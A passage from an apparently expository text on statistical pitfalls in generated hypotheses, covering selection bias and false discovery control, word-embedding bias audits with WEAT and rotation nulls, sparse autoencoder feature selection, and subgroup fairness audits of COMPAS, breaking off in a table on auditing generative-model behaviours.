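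Now suppose this is one of 1,000 tests and BH makes ten discoveries, so its p-value cut-off is 10 × 0.05/1,000 = 0.0005. An estimate must be at least 3.48 points to pass, so every estimate that passes is too high. Power is 25%, and the estimates that pass average 4.08 points, an overestimate of 46%. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) proves that the relative overestimate increases as power falls. Stricter corrections for multiple testing lower power, so they exaggerate the surviving effects more.

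At very low power, even the direction of a significant estimate is unreliable. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a simulated study with 6% power, in which significant estimates averaged 9.7 times the true effect and 24% had the wrong sign. The guide also describes how exaggerated estimates lead to follow-up studies that are too small. A researcher who planned for 80% power using the estimate of 4.08 points would collect 47% of the records needed. The real power would be 49%, so the replication would fail about half the time even though the effect is real.

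Held-back data give unbiased estimates if the analyst reports the estimate for every candidate on the frozen list. Reporting only the candidates that are significant on the held-back data makes the reported effects exaggerated again.

Another remedy is to shrink each estimate towards zero. If the true effects are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation τ, van Zwet and Cator multiply each estimate by

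τ² / (τ² + standard error²).

With τ = 1 point, an estimate of 4.08 becomes 2.04. That is too low for this group, but right on average for groups with the same estimate. The correction depends on choosing a realistic distribution for the true effects.

### Intervals for selected effects

Selection also makes ordinary confidence intervals less reliable. In the winner's-curse simulation described earlier, the 95% interval contains the true value in only 90% of the cases where the effect passes the cut-off.

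The false coverage rate (FCR) is the expected share of reported intervals that miss their true values, counted as zero if the analyst reports none. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) describes a rule by Benjamini and Yekutieli that keeps the FCR at or below α. If the analyst selects R of m effects, each selected effect gets an interval at level

1 − Rα/m.

For ten discoveries from 1,000 tests, the adjusted confidence level is 99.95%. At that level, the interval for an estimate of 4.08 points runs from 0.60 to 7.56, compared with 2.12 to 6.04 at the ordinary 95% level. The adjusted interval is wider but still centred on the exaggerated estimate. The guarantee holds for any selection rule if the estimates are independent.

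The FCR is also an average over the selected effects. *Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems* (2017) points out that the adjusted intervals miss too often for the highest-ranked effects, which readers care about most, and too rarely for those in the middle. An analyst can instead calculate intervals conditional on each effect having been selected. In the simulations of *Direction Preferring Confidence Intervals* (2024), these were shorter in almost all settings. But the analyst has to know the exact selection rule beforehand, which *Post-selection inference for e-value based confidence intervals* (2022) describes as a serious limitation.

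### Significance, size and importance

A p-value depends on both the size of an effect and the amount of data, so a tiny effect can be highly significant. If a condition affects 10.3% of one group and 10.0% of another, with 500,000 people in each, the p-value for the difference is about 0.0000007. In a group of 20 people, eight cases where two are expected give a one-sided p-value of about 0.0004, which is far weaker evidence even though the effect is much larger.

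Hämäläinen and Webb describe two measures of strength. Lift divides the observed frequency of a combination by the frequency expected under independence, and leverage subtracts the expected frequency from the observed one. Lift is about 1.01 for the large group and 4 for the small one. Leverage ranks the large group higher, because it has about 750 more cases than expected and the small group has six more. Someone choosing patients for an expensive test might care more about lift, while someone planning hospital capacity might care more about the number of extra cases.

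If only effects above a certain size matter, the analyst can put that size into the null hypothesis before testing. For instance, testing whether a difference exceeds two percentage points removes the need to discard small effects from the list afterwards.

### Checking a published analysis

Many papers omit details that a reader needs. *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* surveyed DNA methylation studies in eight journals. Of those that mentioned adjusting for multiple tests, about 60% named none of three common methods: Bonferroni, BH or Benjamini-Yekutieli. A reader can ask the following questions about an analysis that generated its own hypotheses:

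1. How many hypotheses could the search have proposed, including those it filtered out or never reported?
2. What exactly is the null hypothesis? For a complicated rule, rejecting independence does not show that the rule improves on a simpler one.
3. How do the p-values allow for the search? The analyst may have corrected for the whole search space, repeated the search on null datasets or tested the findings on held-back data.
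4. Which error rate does the correction control, at what level, and does it require independence or positive dependence between the tests?
5. Were there enough null datasets for a p-value to pass the cut-off, or enough held-back records to detect an effect of plausible size?
6. Did anyone shorten, filter or regroup the list afterwards, including for the abstract?
7. Has anyone tested the findings on new data, with a sample large enough to detect effects smaller than the original estimates?

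## Auditing word embeddings for bias with generated tests

A word embedding gives each word a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, so that words used in similar ways have similar vectors. Programs learn these vectors from large collections of text and pick up stereotypes along with meanings. Embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe were standard in language software in the 2010s, but larger neural networks have since replaced them for most uses. They are still a good test case for generated tests because one audit of them combined several of the methods described so far. In *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) built an algorithm that chooses the groups to compare, writes the hypotheses, repeats its search on randomised data and applies BH to the results.

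### The Word Embedding Association Test

The algorithm's output takes the form of a Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan introduced in 2017. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words such as names and occupations. WEAT replaces reaction times with the cosine of the angle between two word vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

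The researcher picks two sets of target words, X and Y, such as male and female names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as career words and family words. Each target word w gets the score

s(w) = (average cosine of w with the words in A) − (average cosine of w with the words in B).

The test statistic S is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum of the scores in Y. The effect size is

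d = (average score in X − average score in Y) / (standard deviation of the scores of all target words).

*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, 2023) gives an example with four target words. "He" scores 0.5, "man" 0.3, "woman" −0.6 and "she" −0.3, so S is 0.8 − (−0.9) = 1.7, and d is about 1.9. WEAT divides by the spread of all the target words, so its d cannot exceed 2 when X and Y are the same size. Cohen's d divides by the spread within the groups and has no upper limit, yet researchers often read WEAT's d on Cohen's scale, where 0.8 counts as large.

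To calculate the p-value, the researcher splits the target words evenly between X and Y in every possible way and finds the share of splits with a larger S than the real one. Four words allow six splits, and the real one has the largest S, so this usual formula would give a p-value of zero. Counting the real split as well gives 1/6. Eight words in each set allow 12,870 splits, which makes much smaller p-values possible.

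WEAT can test only comparisons that somebody thinks of. Swinger and colleagues point out that an expert in the United States might never test for caste bias against certain Indian surnames. Their algorithm finds the groups itself, which requires a version of WEAT that works with any number of groups.

Scale every vector to length 1. Let xᵢ be the average vector of the names in group i, μ the average of x₁ to xₙ, aᵢ the average vector of the words paired with group i, and c the average vector of all the candidate words. The generalised statistic is

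g = (x₁ − μ)·(a₁ − c) + (x₂ − μ)·(a₂ − c) + … + (xₙ − μ)·(aₙ − c).

For two groups of equal size, S equals g times twice the number of names in a group, so the two versions agree. A large g could come from one strong association or from many weak ones. The algorithm therefore tests each term of the sum separately.

### How the algorithm writes its tests

Swinger and colleagues started from the first names in US Social Security records that at least 1,000 people received between 1938 and 2017. The algorithm then works as follows:

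1. It removes names such as "May" and "Virginia", whose vectors mostly reflect other meanings. A classifier learns to separate names from ordinary words, and the algorithm drops the 20% of names that look least like names.
2. It clusters the remaining names by their vectors into 12 groups, without using any demographic information.
3. It clusters the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words into 64 categories, which turn out to cover topics such as food, occupations and sport.
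4. Within each category, it assigns every word to the name group with the closest average vector. For each group i it then keeps the three assigned words w with the largest values of (xᵢ − μ)·(w − c), where c is now the average vector of that category.
5. It scores each association by (xᵢ − μ)·(a − c), where a is the average vector of the three words.

In the word2vec embedding, one group consisted largely of Israeli names, a group the researchers say they might not have thought to define. The algorithm matched this group with "kosher", "hummus" and "bagel" from the food category.

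With 12 groups and 64 categories, the algorithm can produce 768 associations. It selects them from far more candidates, since an average category has about 470 words, which can form about 17 million sets of three.

### The rotation null

An ordinary test of the three chosen words would greatly overstate the evidence for an association. Suppose the names and words are unrelated, and each word's alignment with a name group follows a normal distribution. The three most closely aligned of 470 words will then average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. A test that treated them as chosen in advance would give a p-value of about one in a million. Nearly every group would appear to have a strong association in every category.

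Swinger and colleagues avoid this by repeating the selection on randomised copies of the embedding. Their null hypothesis is that the names' vectors have a random orientation relative to the words' vectors. To simulate it, they apply a random 300-dimensional rotation to all the name vectors together and leave the word vectors fixed. After each rotation, the algorithm reassigns the words in each category to the rotated groups, picks the best three for each group and computes the new scores. After 10,000 rotations, the p-value of an association is (b + 1)/10,001, where b is the number of rotations in which the same group and category scored at least as high as in the real embedding.

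The algorithm can reuse the original clusters for all 10,000 rotations. A rotation preserves every distance and angle among the names, so they would form the same 12 groups again. The 64 word categories also stay the same because the words do not move. Only the angles between names and words change, and these affect only the choice of words and the scores.

The cleaning step is a small exception. Its classifier removes names such as "Virginia" by comparing names with ordinary words, so it would remove different names after a rotation, but the algorithm does not repeat this step. This probably matters little, since cleaning is meant to remove names that would create misleading associations.

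### What BH could detect

With 768 tests and α = 0.05, the BH threshold for a single discovery is 0.05/768 ≈ 0.000065. The smallest possible p-value is 1/10,001 ≈ 0.0001, so a lone association could never pass, however strong it was. This is the resolution limit described earlier. Two associations could pass together, because the threshold for two is 0.00013. Detecting a lone association would have taken at least 15,359 rotations.

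The limit made no difference to the published results, because all three embeddings had many associations:

| | word2vec | fastText | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Google News | Web pages | Web pages |
| Significant associations | 235 | 160 | 442 |
| Share of 768 possible | 31% | 21% | 58% |
| BH cut-off for that many discoveries | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.029 |
| Crowd agreement, top 12 tests | 72% | 80% | 48% |
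| Rated offensive | 35% | 38% | 24% |

These counts do not rank the embeddings by bias. An association with a p-value of 0.02 would count as a discovery in GloVe but not in fastText, because the BH cut-off loosens as the list of discoveries grows.

Many of the associations also repeat one another. In word2vec, the algorithm associated a group of names whose bearers are on average 70% Hispanic with words for Mexican food, Catholic practice, Latin American currency and drug trafficking. These count as separate discoveries, but they may all arise because such names often appear in Google News stories about Latin America.

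### The crowd's judgement

Swinger and colleagues asked US workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, whether the associations matched common stereotypes. They asked the workers to describe society's stereotypes rather than their own beliefs. The workers saw each name group as five typical names and matched the sets of three words from one category to the groups. For example, they chose which of eight groups best fitted "registered nurse, homemaker, chairwoman". At least 18 workers did each task, and workers earned a bonus for agreeing with the majority.

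The researchers rejected the simpler design of showing workers an association and asking whether it was a stereotype, because people can justify almost any pairing once they have seen it. Many workers did not recognise the names, so the researchers set an entrance test with 36 names, three from each group. Only the 37% who placed more than half correctly took part.

The crowd workers' most common choice matched the algorithm's in 65% of cases across the three embeddings. Workers had 8.1 groups to choose from on average, so random guessing would have matched about 12% of the time. Another 13 to 15 workers then rated how offensive the matched associations were.

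The agreement figures cannot serve as a check on the false discovery rate. The crowd saw only the 12 highest-scoring of 64 categories for each embedding. A match shows that people share an association, and many people would match "kosher" to Israeli names without prejudice. A mismatch may mean that the embedding contains an association few Americans know about, which is the kind of finding an automatic search is supposed to add.

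### Removing the names

Swinger and colleagues argue that deleting names from job applications would not prevent bias, because the words associated with a group are also associated with each other. In word2vec, "hostess" is closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback", a position in American football, while "cab driver" is closer to "cornerback". An applicant's sport could therefore affect which jobs a program recommends.

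To measure this, they took every case in which two groups both had significant associations in the same two categories. In each category, they subtracted one group's average word vector from the other's, and they counted the case as a potential indirect bias if the two differences had a positive dot product. The dot product was positive in 99% of 2,713 cases in word2vec, 98% of 1,125 in fastText and 97% of 1,796 in GloVe.

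A high figure was likely because the algorithm had chosen all these words for their alignment with the names. If each of the two word differences had a cosine of 0.3 with the difference between the name groups and were otherwise random, their dot product in 300 dimensions would be positive about 96% of the time. So 50% is the wrong baseline for judging the 97% to 99%, though proxies for group membership are still a real problem.

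The GloVe figures also conflict. Any arrangement of 442 significant associations in a grid of 12 groups and 64 categories contains at least 12,000 cases of this kind, so 442 and 1,796 cannot both be right under the stated definition.

### What rejecting a random rotation shows

Names are unlikely to have a random orientation relative to other words, because the same program learned the vectors for both from the same sentences. Any property that affects the vectors of names and words alike can align them. If common and rare words tended to point in different directions, a group of common names would align with the common words in every category. The rotation test would then correctly reject its null hypothesis of random orientation, even though stereotypes had not caused the alignment.

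The rotation also assumes that every direction in the embedding is equally important, a property called isotropy. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) measured how far seven models depart from it. In an isotropic embedding, randomly chosen vectors have an average cosine near 0. The average was 0.059 for word2vec and 0.192 for a small version of GloVe. For GPT-2, an early language model, it was 0.997, so nearly all the vectors pointed in almost the same direction.

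Swinger and colleagues subtract averages from the names and the words, which removes a direction common to all vectors but does not correct for vectors that vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose that names and words vary only within the same 30 of the 300 dimensions. The cosine between two unrelated directions in those 30 dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√30, or 0.18, so a cosine of 0.18 or more arises by chance about 16% of the time. A random rotation in all 300 dimensions moves the names mostly out of those 30. The standard deviation is then only 1/√300, or 0.058, and the same cosine gets a p-value of about 0.001. The difference in variation between directions is less extreme in real embeddings, but the error is in the same direction, so the published p-values are probably too small.

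One remedy is to whiten the embedding before testing, rescaling it so that the vectors vary equally in all directions. Ono and colleagues did this for the ten standard WEAT comparisons in all seven models. Of the 70 results, 12 lost significance and 10 gained it. Eight of the 12 losses were in tests that compare European American and African American names. In GloVe, one of these effect sizes fell from 0.95 to 0.24. In GPT-2, weapons were more strongly associated with pleasant words than musical instruments were (d = −0.87), but whitening reversed the direction of the effect (d = 1.05).

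Some of these changes may mean little, since Ono and colleagues classified results by whether p was below 0.05, without correcting for 70 tests, so a p-value that moves from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as a lost result. Whitening also does not clearly improve every embedding. It brought GloVe's cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity on three benchmarks, but word2vec improved on one and got worse on two. Still, a finding that disappears under a reasonable rescaling is weak evidence of a stereotype.

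### One null hypothesis or 768?

BH requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent, and nobody has shown that these tests are. Within each category, a word assigned to one name group can't be assigned to another. The directions xᵢ − μ also add up to zero, so words that point towards one group tend to point away from some of the others. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction allows for any dependence, but it would divide every threshold by 7.2, lowering the cut-off for 235 discoveries from 0.015 to 0.002.

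An analyst could use the stored results to check directly, with little extra computation, whether the procedure meets its 5% target when names and words are unrelated. Each rotation has already produced a full set of 768 scores, so the analyst could treat each rotated copy in turn as the real embedding, compute its p-values from the other copies and apply BH. The analyst would then compare the share of copies with any discoveries to the 5% target.

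A deeper problem is that the rotation null is a single hypothesis about the whole embedding, under which none of the 768 associations is real. Knowing that it is false does not show which associations are real and which are accidental. BH therefore guarantees only that randomly oriented names would rarely produce any discoveries. The 5% target is usually read to mean that about 12 of the 235 word2vec associations are false on average. That reading requires a separate null hypothesis for each combination of group and category, and p-values that are valid for the true null hypotheses when other associations are real.

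Shared directions make this hard. If several categories contain words that differ by gender, a group of female names will align with all of them. The analyst would need null datasets that preserve the gender association while removing others, such as an association between the same names and a religion. A single random rotation of all the names removes both associations, much as shuffling the oedema column removed the effect of pregnancy in the earlier example.

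### What the p-values generalise to

In a medical study, a p-value usually accounts for chance variation in which patients were sampled. Swinger and colleagues tested three fixed embeddings, using names and frequent words that were not randomly sampled from a larger population. Their p-values compare each embedding with hypothetical rotated ones, so they cannot be used to predict what another embedding trained on similar text would contain.

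Training is partly random. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) trained GloVe repeatedly on 20 years of *New York Times* articles with different random seeds. The WEAT effect linking science with men and the arts with women averaged 1.14, with a standard deviation of 0.12 between runs. On a smaller collection of simplified Wikipedia articles, the effect for musical instruments and weapons averaged 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.21, so its sign depended on the seed.

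The choice of articles usually mattered less, unless someone picked them deliberately. Brunet and colleagues removed 36 random sets of articles, and only two of the removals changed an effect significantly, about what chance would produce. They also developed a method for finding the most influential articles, and removing just 0.07% of the *New York Times* collection with it reversed the association between gender and science. Rare words were the most sensitive, because a few articles determine their vectors. Many first names are rare too, although averaging hundreds of names per group should reduce the problem.

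Training settings also affect bias measures. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, examined an older measure, the average absolute cosine between supposedly neutral words and a gender direction. This measure varied more with the number of dimensions than with the training text. Geometry explains part of this, since the average absolute cosine between random directions is about 0.11 in 50 dimensions and 0.05 in 300. An earlier audit had reported 0.08 for occupations in the 300-dimensional Google News embedding and concluded that the embedding was biased.

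Mirzaev and colleagues also resampled the word lists used in the measure. The difference between Reddit's politics and pictures forums was then far from significant (p > 0.5), but the programming forum still scored higher than the politics forum (p < 0.001).

### Selecting and testing in the same embedding

Ferrer-Aran, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020) also generated bias tests automatically in *Discovering and Interpreting Biased Concepts in Online Communities*, but did not repeat the selection on randomised data. They trained an embedding on comments from TheRedPill, a Reddit forum known for hostility to women. Their method scores each word by its closeness to female terms relative to male ones, weights the score by how common the word is, and keeps words more than four standard deviations above the average. It does the same for male terms and clusters the kept words. It then applies WEAT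 to the clusters in the same embedding, with BH at 10%.

The method kept 216 words for women and 194 for men, in 195 clusters. Every test passed, with p-values between 0.0012 and 0.015. This was expected, because the method had selected the words for the property that WEAT measures. Words selected this way from random vectors would also tend to pass. BH cannot correct for this selection, for the same reason that it cannot correct the earlier test on the cell clusters.

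Ferrer-Aran and colleagues' stability check is more informative. They trained four more embeddings, each on a random half of the comments, and repeated the search. They labelled each cluster with a topic, such as appearance or power, and compared the main topics with the original ones. The average overlap was 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, for both women and men. This is not an independent replication, because each half is part of the original data.

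An analyst who has the training text can run a proper held-out test. The analyst splits the text in half, keeping each discussion whole, and trains an embedding on each half. They then search the first embedding for associations and test the chosen ones in the second. Those associations would have to appear in text that wasn't used to choose them, although a flaw shared by both embeddings could still produce them.

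### Averages, pairs and a Bayesian alternative

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak criticise WEAT for averaging the cosines of individual word pairs before testing, which hides how much the pairs vary. They simulated 16 target words and 16 attribute words with no bias by drawing all the distances from one normal distribution. They then deliberately picked a split of the target words with an effect size of 1.27 and a low p-value. A plot of the individual distances showed no obvious bias. But this example does not count against the test, because anyone who searches through all 12,870 possible splits can find one with a low p-value.

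Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also report that about 38% of 10,000 unbiased simulated datasets had an effect size at least as extreme as 1.27. This does not fit the simulation they describe. With 16 independent scores, the effect size has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so fewer than 1% of datasets should be that extreme. WEAT's p-value is valid only for testing whether the split of the target words matters for these particular attribute words. It does not account for the choice of attribute words, and they have a stronger case on this point because the lists are short and somewhat arbitrary.

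Testing the individual pairs instead can be much worse, because each word appears in many pairs. In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Yadav (2026) made and then corrected this mistake in an audit of models that embed whole texts to match people to jobs. The audit compared biographies of men and women in the same occupation. The first version treated up to 290 million pairs of biographies as independent, although the biographies came from only a few thousand people. As a result, a difference of 0.0046 in average cosine similarity between two models had a p-value of almost zero.

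Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's alternative is a hierarchical Bayesian model, which lies between the two approaches. For each target word it estimates four average distances:

- to stereotypes about the word's own group
- to stereotypes about other groups
- to ordinary human attributes
- to neutral words

The estimates for all the target words inform one another, so a word with little data does not get an extreme value.

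The control words changed how the distances could be interpreted. In the Google News and GloVe embeddings, religious words such as "mosque" and "rabbi" were no closer to stereotypes about their own religion than to stereotypes about other religions. Gender words were much closer to gender stereotypes than to neutral words, but they were about equally close to male and female stereotypes, which a researcher could not have learned from the distance between "she" and "nurse" alone.

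These results do not show that the embeddings lack bias. The religion list has only 15 target words and 11 attributes, so the uncertainty is large. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also judge differences by whether intervals overlap, which they admit is crude. And a Bayesian model does not protect against selection if it is fitted only to the three words that an algorithm picked from 470. It would have to include all the candidates to shrink the most extreme estimates.

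### Whether few findings mean little bias

Swinger and colleagues suggest that an embedding in which the algorithm finds little or no bias may be safe to use. They ran the algorithm on a version of word2vec that other researchers had altered to remove gender bias. It found far fewer significant associations for the most strongly gendered name groups, and none for the two most male groups. But the names still fell into clusters that ranged from 5% to 99% female. Associations with ethnicity and religion also remained, as expected after a correction aimed at gender.

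The alteration may have changed the measurement more than the stereotypes. When Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak examined a similar correction to an embedding trained on Reddit, the gap between male and female stereotypes shrank slightly, mostly because both moved together. After a correction for religion, the words for Muslims kept much the same pattern of associations.

The algorithm also cannot test groups it does not find. No cluster of first names corresponded to Asian Americans, even when the researchers asked for more clusters. Clustering surnames did produce one, with names such as Yu, Feng and Nakamura. Swinger and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may miss small minorities and groups whose names do not differ from other people's. If the algorithm reports no biases for such a group, it may not have tested that group at all.

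### Newer text and image models

Modern embedding models convert a sentence or a whole document into a single vector, and companies use them to search documents and rank job applicants. Names still strongly affect these vectors. *What is in a name?* (2025) reports that such models can rate stories that share characters' names as more similar than stories that share a plot.

Yadav's corrected audit shows that these vectors are hard to interpret. For each model, it scores each of 28 occupations by the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies, then compares the models across occupations. A lower score counts as more bias. Training a model to imitate another model's outputs lowered the score by 0.18 to 0.19, with a p-value below 10⁻⁸. A two-sided test on 28 pairs can give a p-value that small only if the scores for all 28 occupations change in the same direction.

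Such a uniform change could also mean that all texts became less similar to each other, whatever the person's gender. When Yadav centred the vectors or removed their dominant directions, the difference became unstable and sometimes changed sign, so Yadav does not treat it as conclusive by itself. Comparing men's biographies with other men's would have been a useful baseline.

The unit of analysis matters for image models too. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) audits models that turn an image into vectors and use a text prompt to decide which part to focus on. Its 26 main tests treat each set of images as one observation, and all 26 remain significant after BH correction at 5%. These p-values take the prompts as fixed, and when the analysis also resampled the prompts, the weakest of the main contrasts was no longer distinguishable from zero. Audits that generate prompts automatically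 should therefore account for variation across prompts, since a finding may depend on the wording.

### Features inside language models

Researchers now also search for concepts inside language models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features correspond to recognisable concepts, so an auditor could test every feature for a link with race or gender. This would be the same kind of search as the one through word categories, with tens of thousands of candidates.

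*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied FDR control to such a search, though it used positive and negative film reviews rather than social bias. The method gives every feature a "knockoff", an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the reviews' labels. A classifier receives both the features and the knockoffs, and each feature's score is its weight minus its knockoff's weight. An irrelevant feature is equally likely to score positive or negative, so the negative scores serve the same purpose as the mirror scores described earlier.

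The study started with 32,768 features and kept the 512 most active. This filter is safe because it ignores the labels. At a target FDR of 10%, the study selected 129 of the 512. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% carry no relevant information, but FDR control does not limit how many relevant features a method misses.

The 10% target is also uncertain. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a normal distribution, but sparse features are zero most of the time. One of the ten highest-scoring features was active in only 5% of cases. A normally distributed copy would almost never be exactly zero, so a classifier could tell the two apart even if neither was related to the reviews.

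Even a feature with a real association may have little effect on the model's output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, selected features with BH and then switched them off. In one example, chosen after the main analysis, BH selected 39 features for a prompt about the language spoken in Turkey. Switching off the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability of the answer "Turkish", but switching off the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Across four combinations of models and autoencoders, associations correctly predicted whether switching off a feature would raise or lower the output in only 17% to 35% of cases. A calculation based on the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small internal changes, was right in 91% to 97%.

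An audit can also miss a bias that is present. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) studies language models that decide on mortgage applications. Changing a model's internal activity along a direction linked to race affected its decisions, yet a search with sparse autoencoders found no race-related features. The information may be spread across many features, or the autoencoders, with about 16,000 features, may have been too small to isolate it. Auditors can avoid interpreting internal features by testing the decisions directly. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) does this with generated hypotheses, using separate inputs to propose and to test them.

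## Auditing the behaviour of classifiers and generative models

An auditor can also ignore a model's internal workings and test what it does. A classifier sorts cases into categories, such as defendants into high and low risk, and its auditor usually has one fixed table of past predictions and outcomes. The auditor can divide that table into many subgroups, all drawn from the same records. A generative model writes text or draws images on request, so its auditor can get fresh data by sending more prompts. Each prompt takes time and money, so the auditor has to choose which behaviours to test.

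### Disparities between subgroups

A classifier can have similar error rates for men and women, and for each race, and still do badly on young women of one race. Auditors therefore examine combinations of race, sex and age, which multiplies the tests. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, define the disparity of a subgroup G as

ε(G) = (average of L among the members of G) − θ,

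where L scores the model's performance on one person and θ is a target. To audit false positives in predictions of reoffending, the auditor keeps only the people who did not reoffend. L is 1 if the model called the person high risk and 0 otherwise, and θ is the average of L over everyone kept. The null hypothesis for each subgroup is that its disparity is at most some tolerance, such as five percentage points.

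Cherian and Candès distinguish between flagging a subgroup and certifying it. An auditor flags a subgroup when the data show that its disparity exceeds the tolerance, and certifies it when the data show that the model performs adequately on it. Cherian and Candès control the FDR for flags, since a false flag leads to some unnecessary investigation. For certification, they want all certificates to be correct simultaneously with high probability, because a false one could leave people exposed to a harmful model.

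### Bounds for all subgroups at once

For certification they use the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by drawing new datasets from the one at hand:

1. Draw n records with replacement from the n in the table.
2. Recompute every subgroup's disparity and subtract its value in the real table.
3. Scale these differences and record the largest one over all subgroups.
4. Repeat, for example 500 times, and find the value t* that 95% of the recorded maxima do not exceed.

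The lower limit for each subgroup is its estimated disparity minus a margin based on t*. Like the minimum-p method, this compares each result with the most extreme one in the whole search, so it accounts for overlap between subgroups.

The usefulness of the limits depends on the scaling. Without scaling, the smallest subgroups, whose estimates vary widely, would determine every maximum. The simplest scaling that works gives a margin of t*/(share of records)², so a subgroup with 1% of the records has a margin 16 times as wide as one with 4%. A refined version reduces this ratio to two by making the margin proportional to 1/√(share) for subgroups above a chosen minimum share. Below the minimum, the margin still grows quickly. If the minimum is 1%, a subgroup with 0.5% has a margin four times as wide as one with 1%.

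Cherian and Candès prove that the error rate approaches its nominal level as the data grow. In one of their simulations, the refined 90% limits all held in 81% to 89% of trials with 100 to 1,600 records, so in small audits the limits hold somewhat less often than stated.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative to the bootstrap. The method measures how unevenly one would have to weight the records to make the disparities equal their hypothesised values. In the paper's simulations, the 95% regions contained the true disparities 94% to 95% of the time for a slower version of the method and 91% to 95% for a faster one, against 89% to 93% for the bootstrap. But the bootstrap's shortfall did not shrink when the number of records rose from 2,000 to 8,000, which conflicts with Cherian and Candès's theorem, so the comparison may not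 have used the bootstrap as they intended. The gain in speed is clearer, since a full simulation with ten subgroups and 4,000 records took 50 minutes with the bootstrap and about two seconds with the faster version.

### Flagging subgroups in COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Cherian and Candès audited its predictions for 6,781 people, using data that the news organisation ProPublica obtained in 2016. They tested all combinations of race, sex and age group, and report 48 subgroups in one place of their paper and 58 in another.

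The test statistic is the estimated disparity minus the tolerance, divided by a bootstrap estimate of the standard error. Comparing it with a standard normal distribution gives a p-value. Suppose a subgroup's false positive rate is 12 points above average, with a standard error of 3 points. If the tolerance is 5 points, the statistic is (12 − 5)/3 = 2.33 and the p-value is 0.0098. With 48 subgroups and a target FDR of 10%, BH would flag this subgroup only if it flagged at least five in total.

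The subgroup "women under 25" shares members with both "women" and "under 25", so their tests are dependent, and BH needs some assurance about the form of that dependence. Cherian and Candès prove that the dependence is positive if L is always 0 or 1. If a and b are the true averages of L in two subgroups, each shared member contributes (L − a)(L − b) to the covariance between the two estimates. This equals (1 − a)(1 − b) when L is 1 and ab when L is 0, and neither can be negative. With a score such as squared error, a shared member's value can lie between the two averages and make the product negative.

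The proof also assumes that the auditor knows θ. In the COMPAS audit, θ is an average over the same people, so if men are above it, women must be below it. Cherian and Candès expect BH to control the FDR anyway. They tested this on an income-prediction task with Californian census data, including two settings that break the proof's assumptions, and the FDR stayed well below 10% at every sample size. However, most of the true disparities were far below the tolerance, which makes false flags rare. The trials therefore provide little evidence about the harder case where many disparities lie almost exactly at the tolerance.

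With a 5-point tolerance and a 10% target, the audit flagged nearly every subgroup of people under 25 for a high false positive rate. Among African American defendants, too, it flagged the younger ones. An audit by race alone would not have shown that the problem affects young defendants generally.

COMPAS's makers argue that the positive predictive value, the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend, is a fairer measure. Cherian and Candès certified with 90% confidence that this value is at least 1.87 percentage points higher for African American defendants than for white ones. A group can have both a higher false positive rate and a higher predictive value if more of its members reoffend. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend, and the tool labels 40 of them and 15 of the others high risk. The false positive rate is 30% and the predictive value is 73%. In another group of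 100, 20 people reoffend, and the tool labels 12 of them and 8 of the others high risk. The false positive rate is then 10% and the predictive value is 60%.

The audit also flagged three subgroups for a predictive value at least 5 points below average: women, women under 25 and white women under 25. Each subgroup contains the next, so these may be one finding counted three times.

Tang and colleagues also applied their method to COMPAS. It flagged African American men under 25 for an unusually high rate of high-risk predictions and white women for an unusually low one. Because these are rates of predictions rather than errors, even accurate predictions could produce them if the groups reoffend at different rates. Their proof that flagging controls the FDR covers only subgroups that do not overlap.

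When there are too many possible subgroups to list, Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the table in two. An algorithm such as a regression tree proposes subgroups using one part, and the auditor tests them on the other part with BH. This is the held-back test described earlier, and it loses power for small subgroups in the same way.

### Behaviours as testable claims

If a model is still in use, an auditor can keep collecting data beyond the first table. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) describes a sceptic who bets against a model's fairness as each result comes in, with her winnings measuring the evidence of unfairness. Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply the same approach to generative models, where the program must also choose what to bet on.

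Here, a behaviour is a pattern in a model's outputs that a statistical test can confirm. For example, the null hypothesis might be that the model writes more than 100 words at most 20% of the time when asked to summarise a famous novel. A single long summary would not be enough to reject this hypothesis, just as one successful attack on a chatbot does not establish which kinds of request it generally mishandles. The auditing program can send only a fixed number of prompts and must return a list of behaviours.

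Madras and colleagues tried this on five tasks, with language models acting as the auditors:

| Task | What the auditor looks for | Prompts per run |
|---|---|---|
| Word count | Dishes whose recipes are often shorter in English than in French | 900 |
| Hedging | Contested topics that the model discusses without any hedging words | 600 |
| Cats | Prompts that affect how often an image model draws orange cats | 400 |
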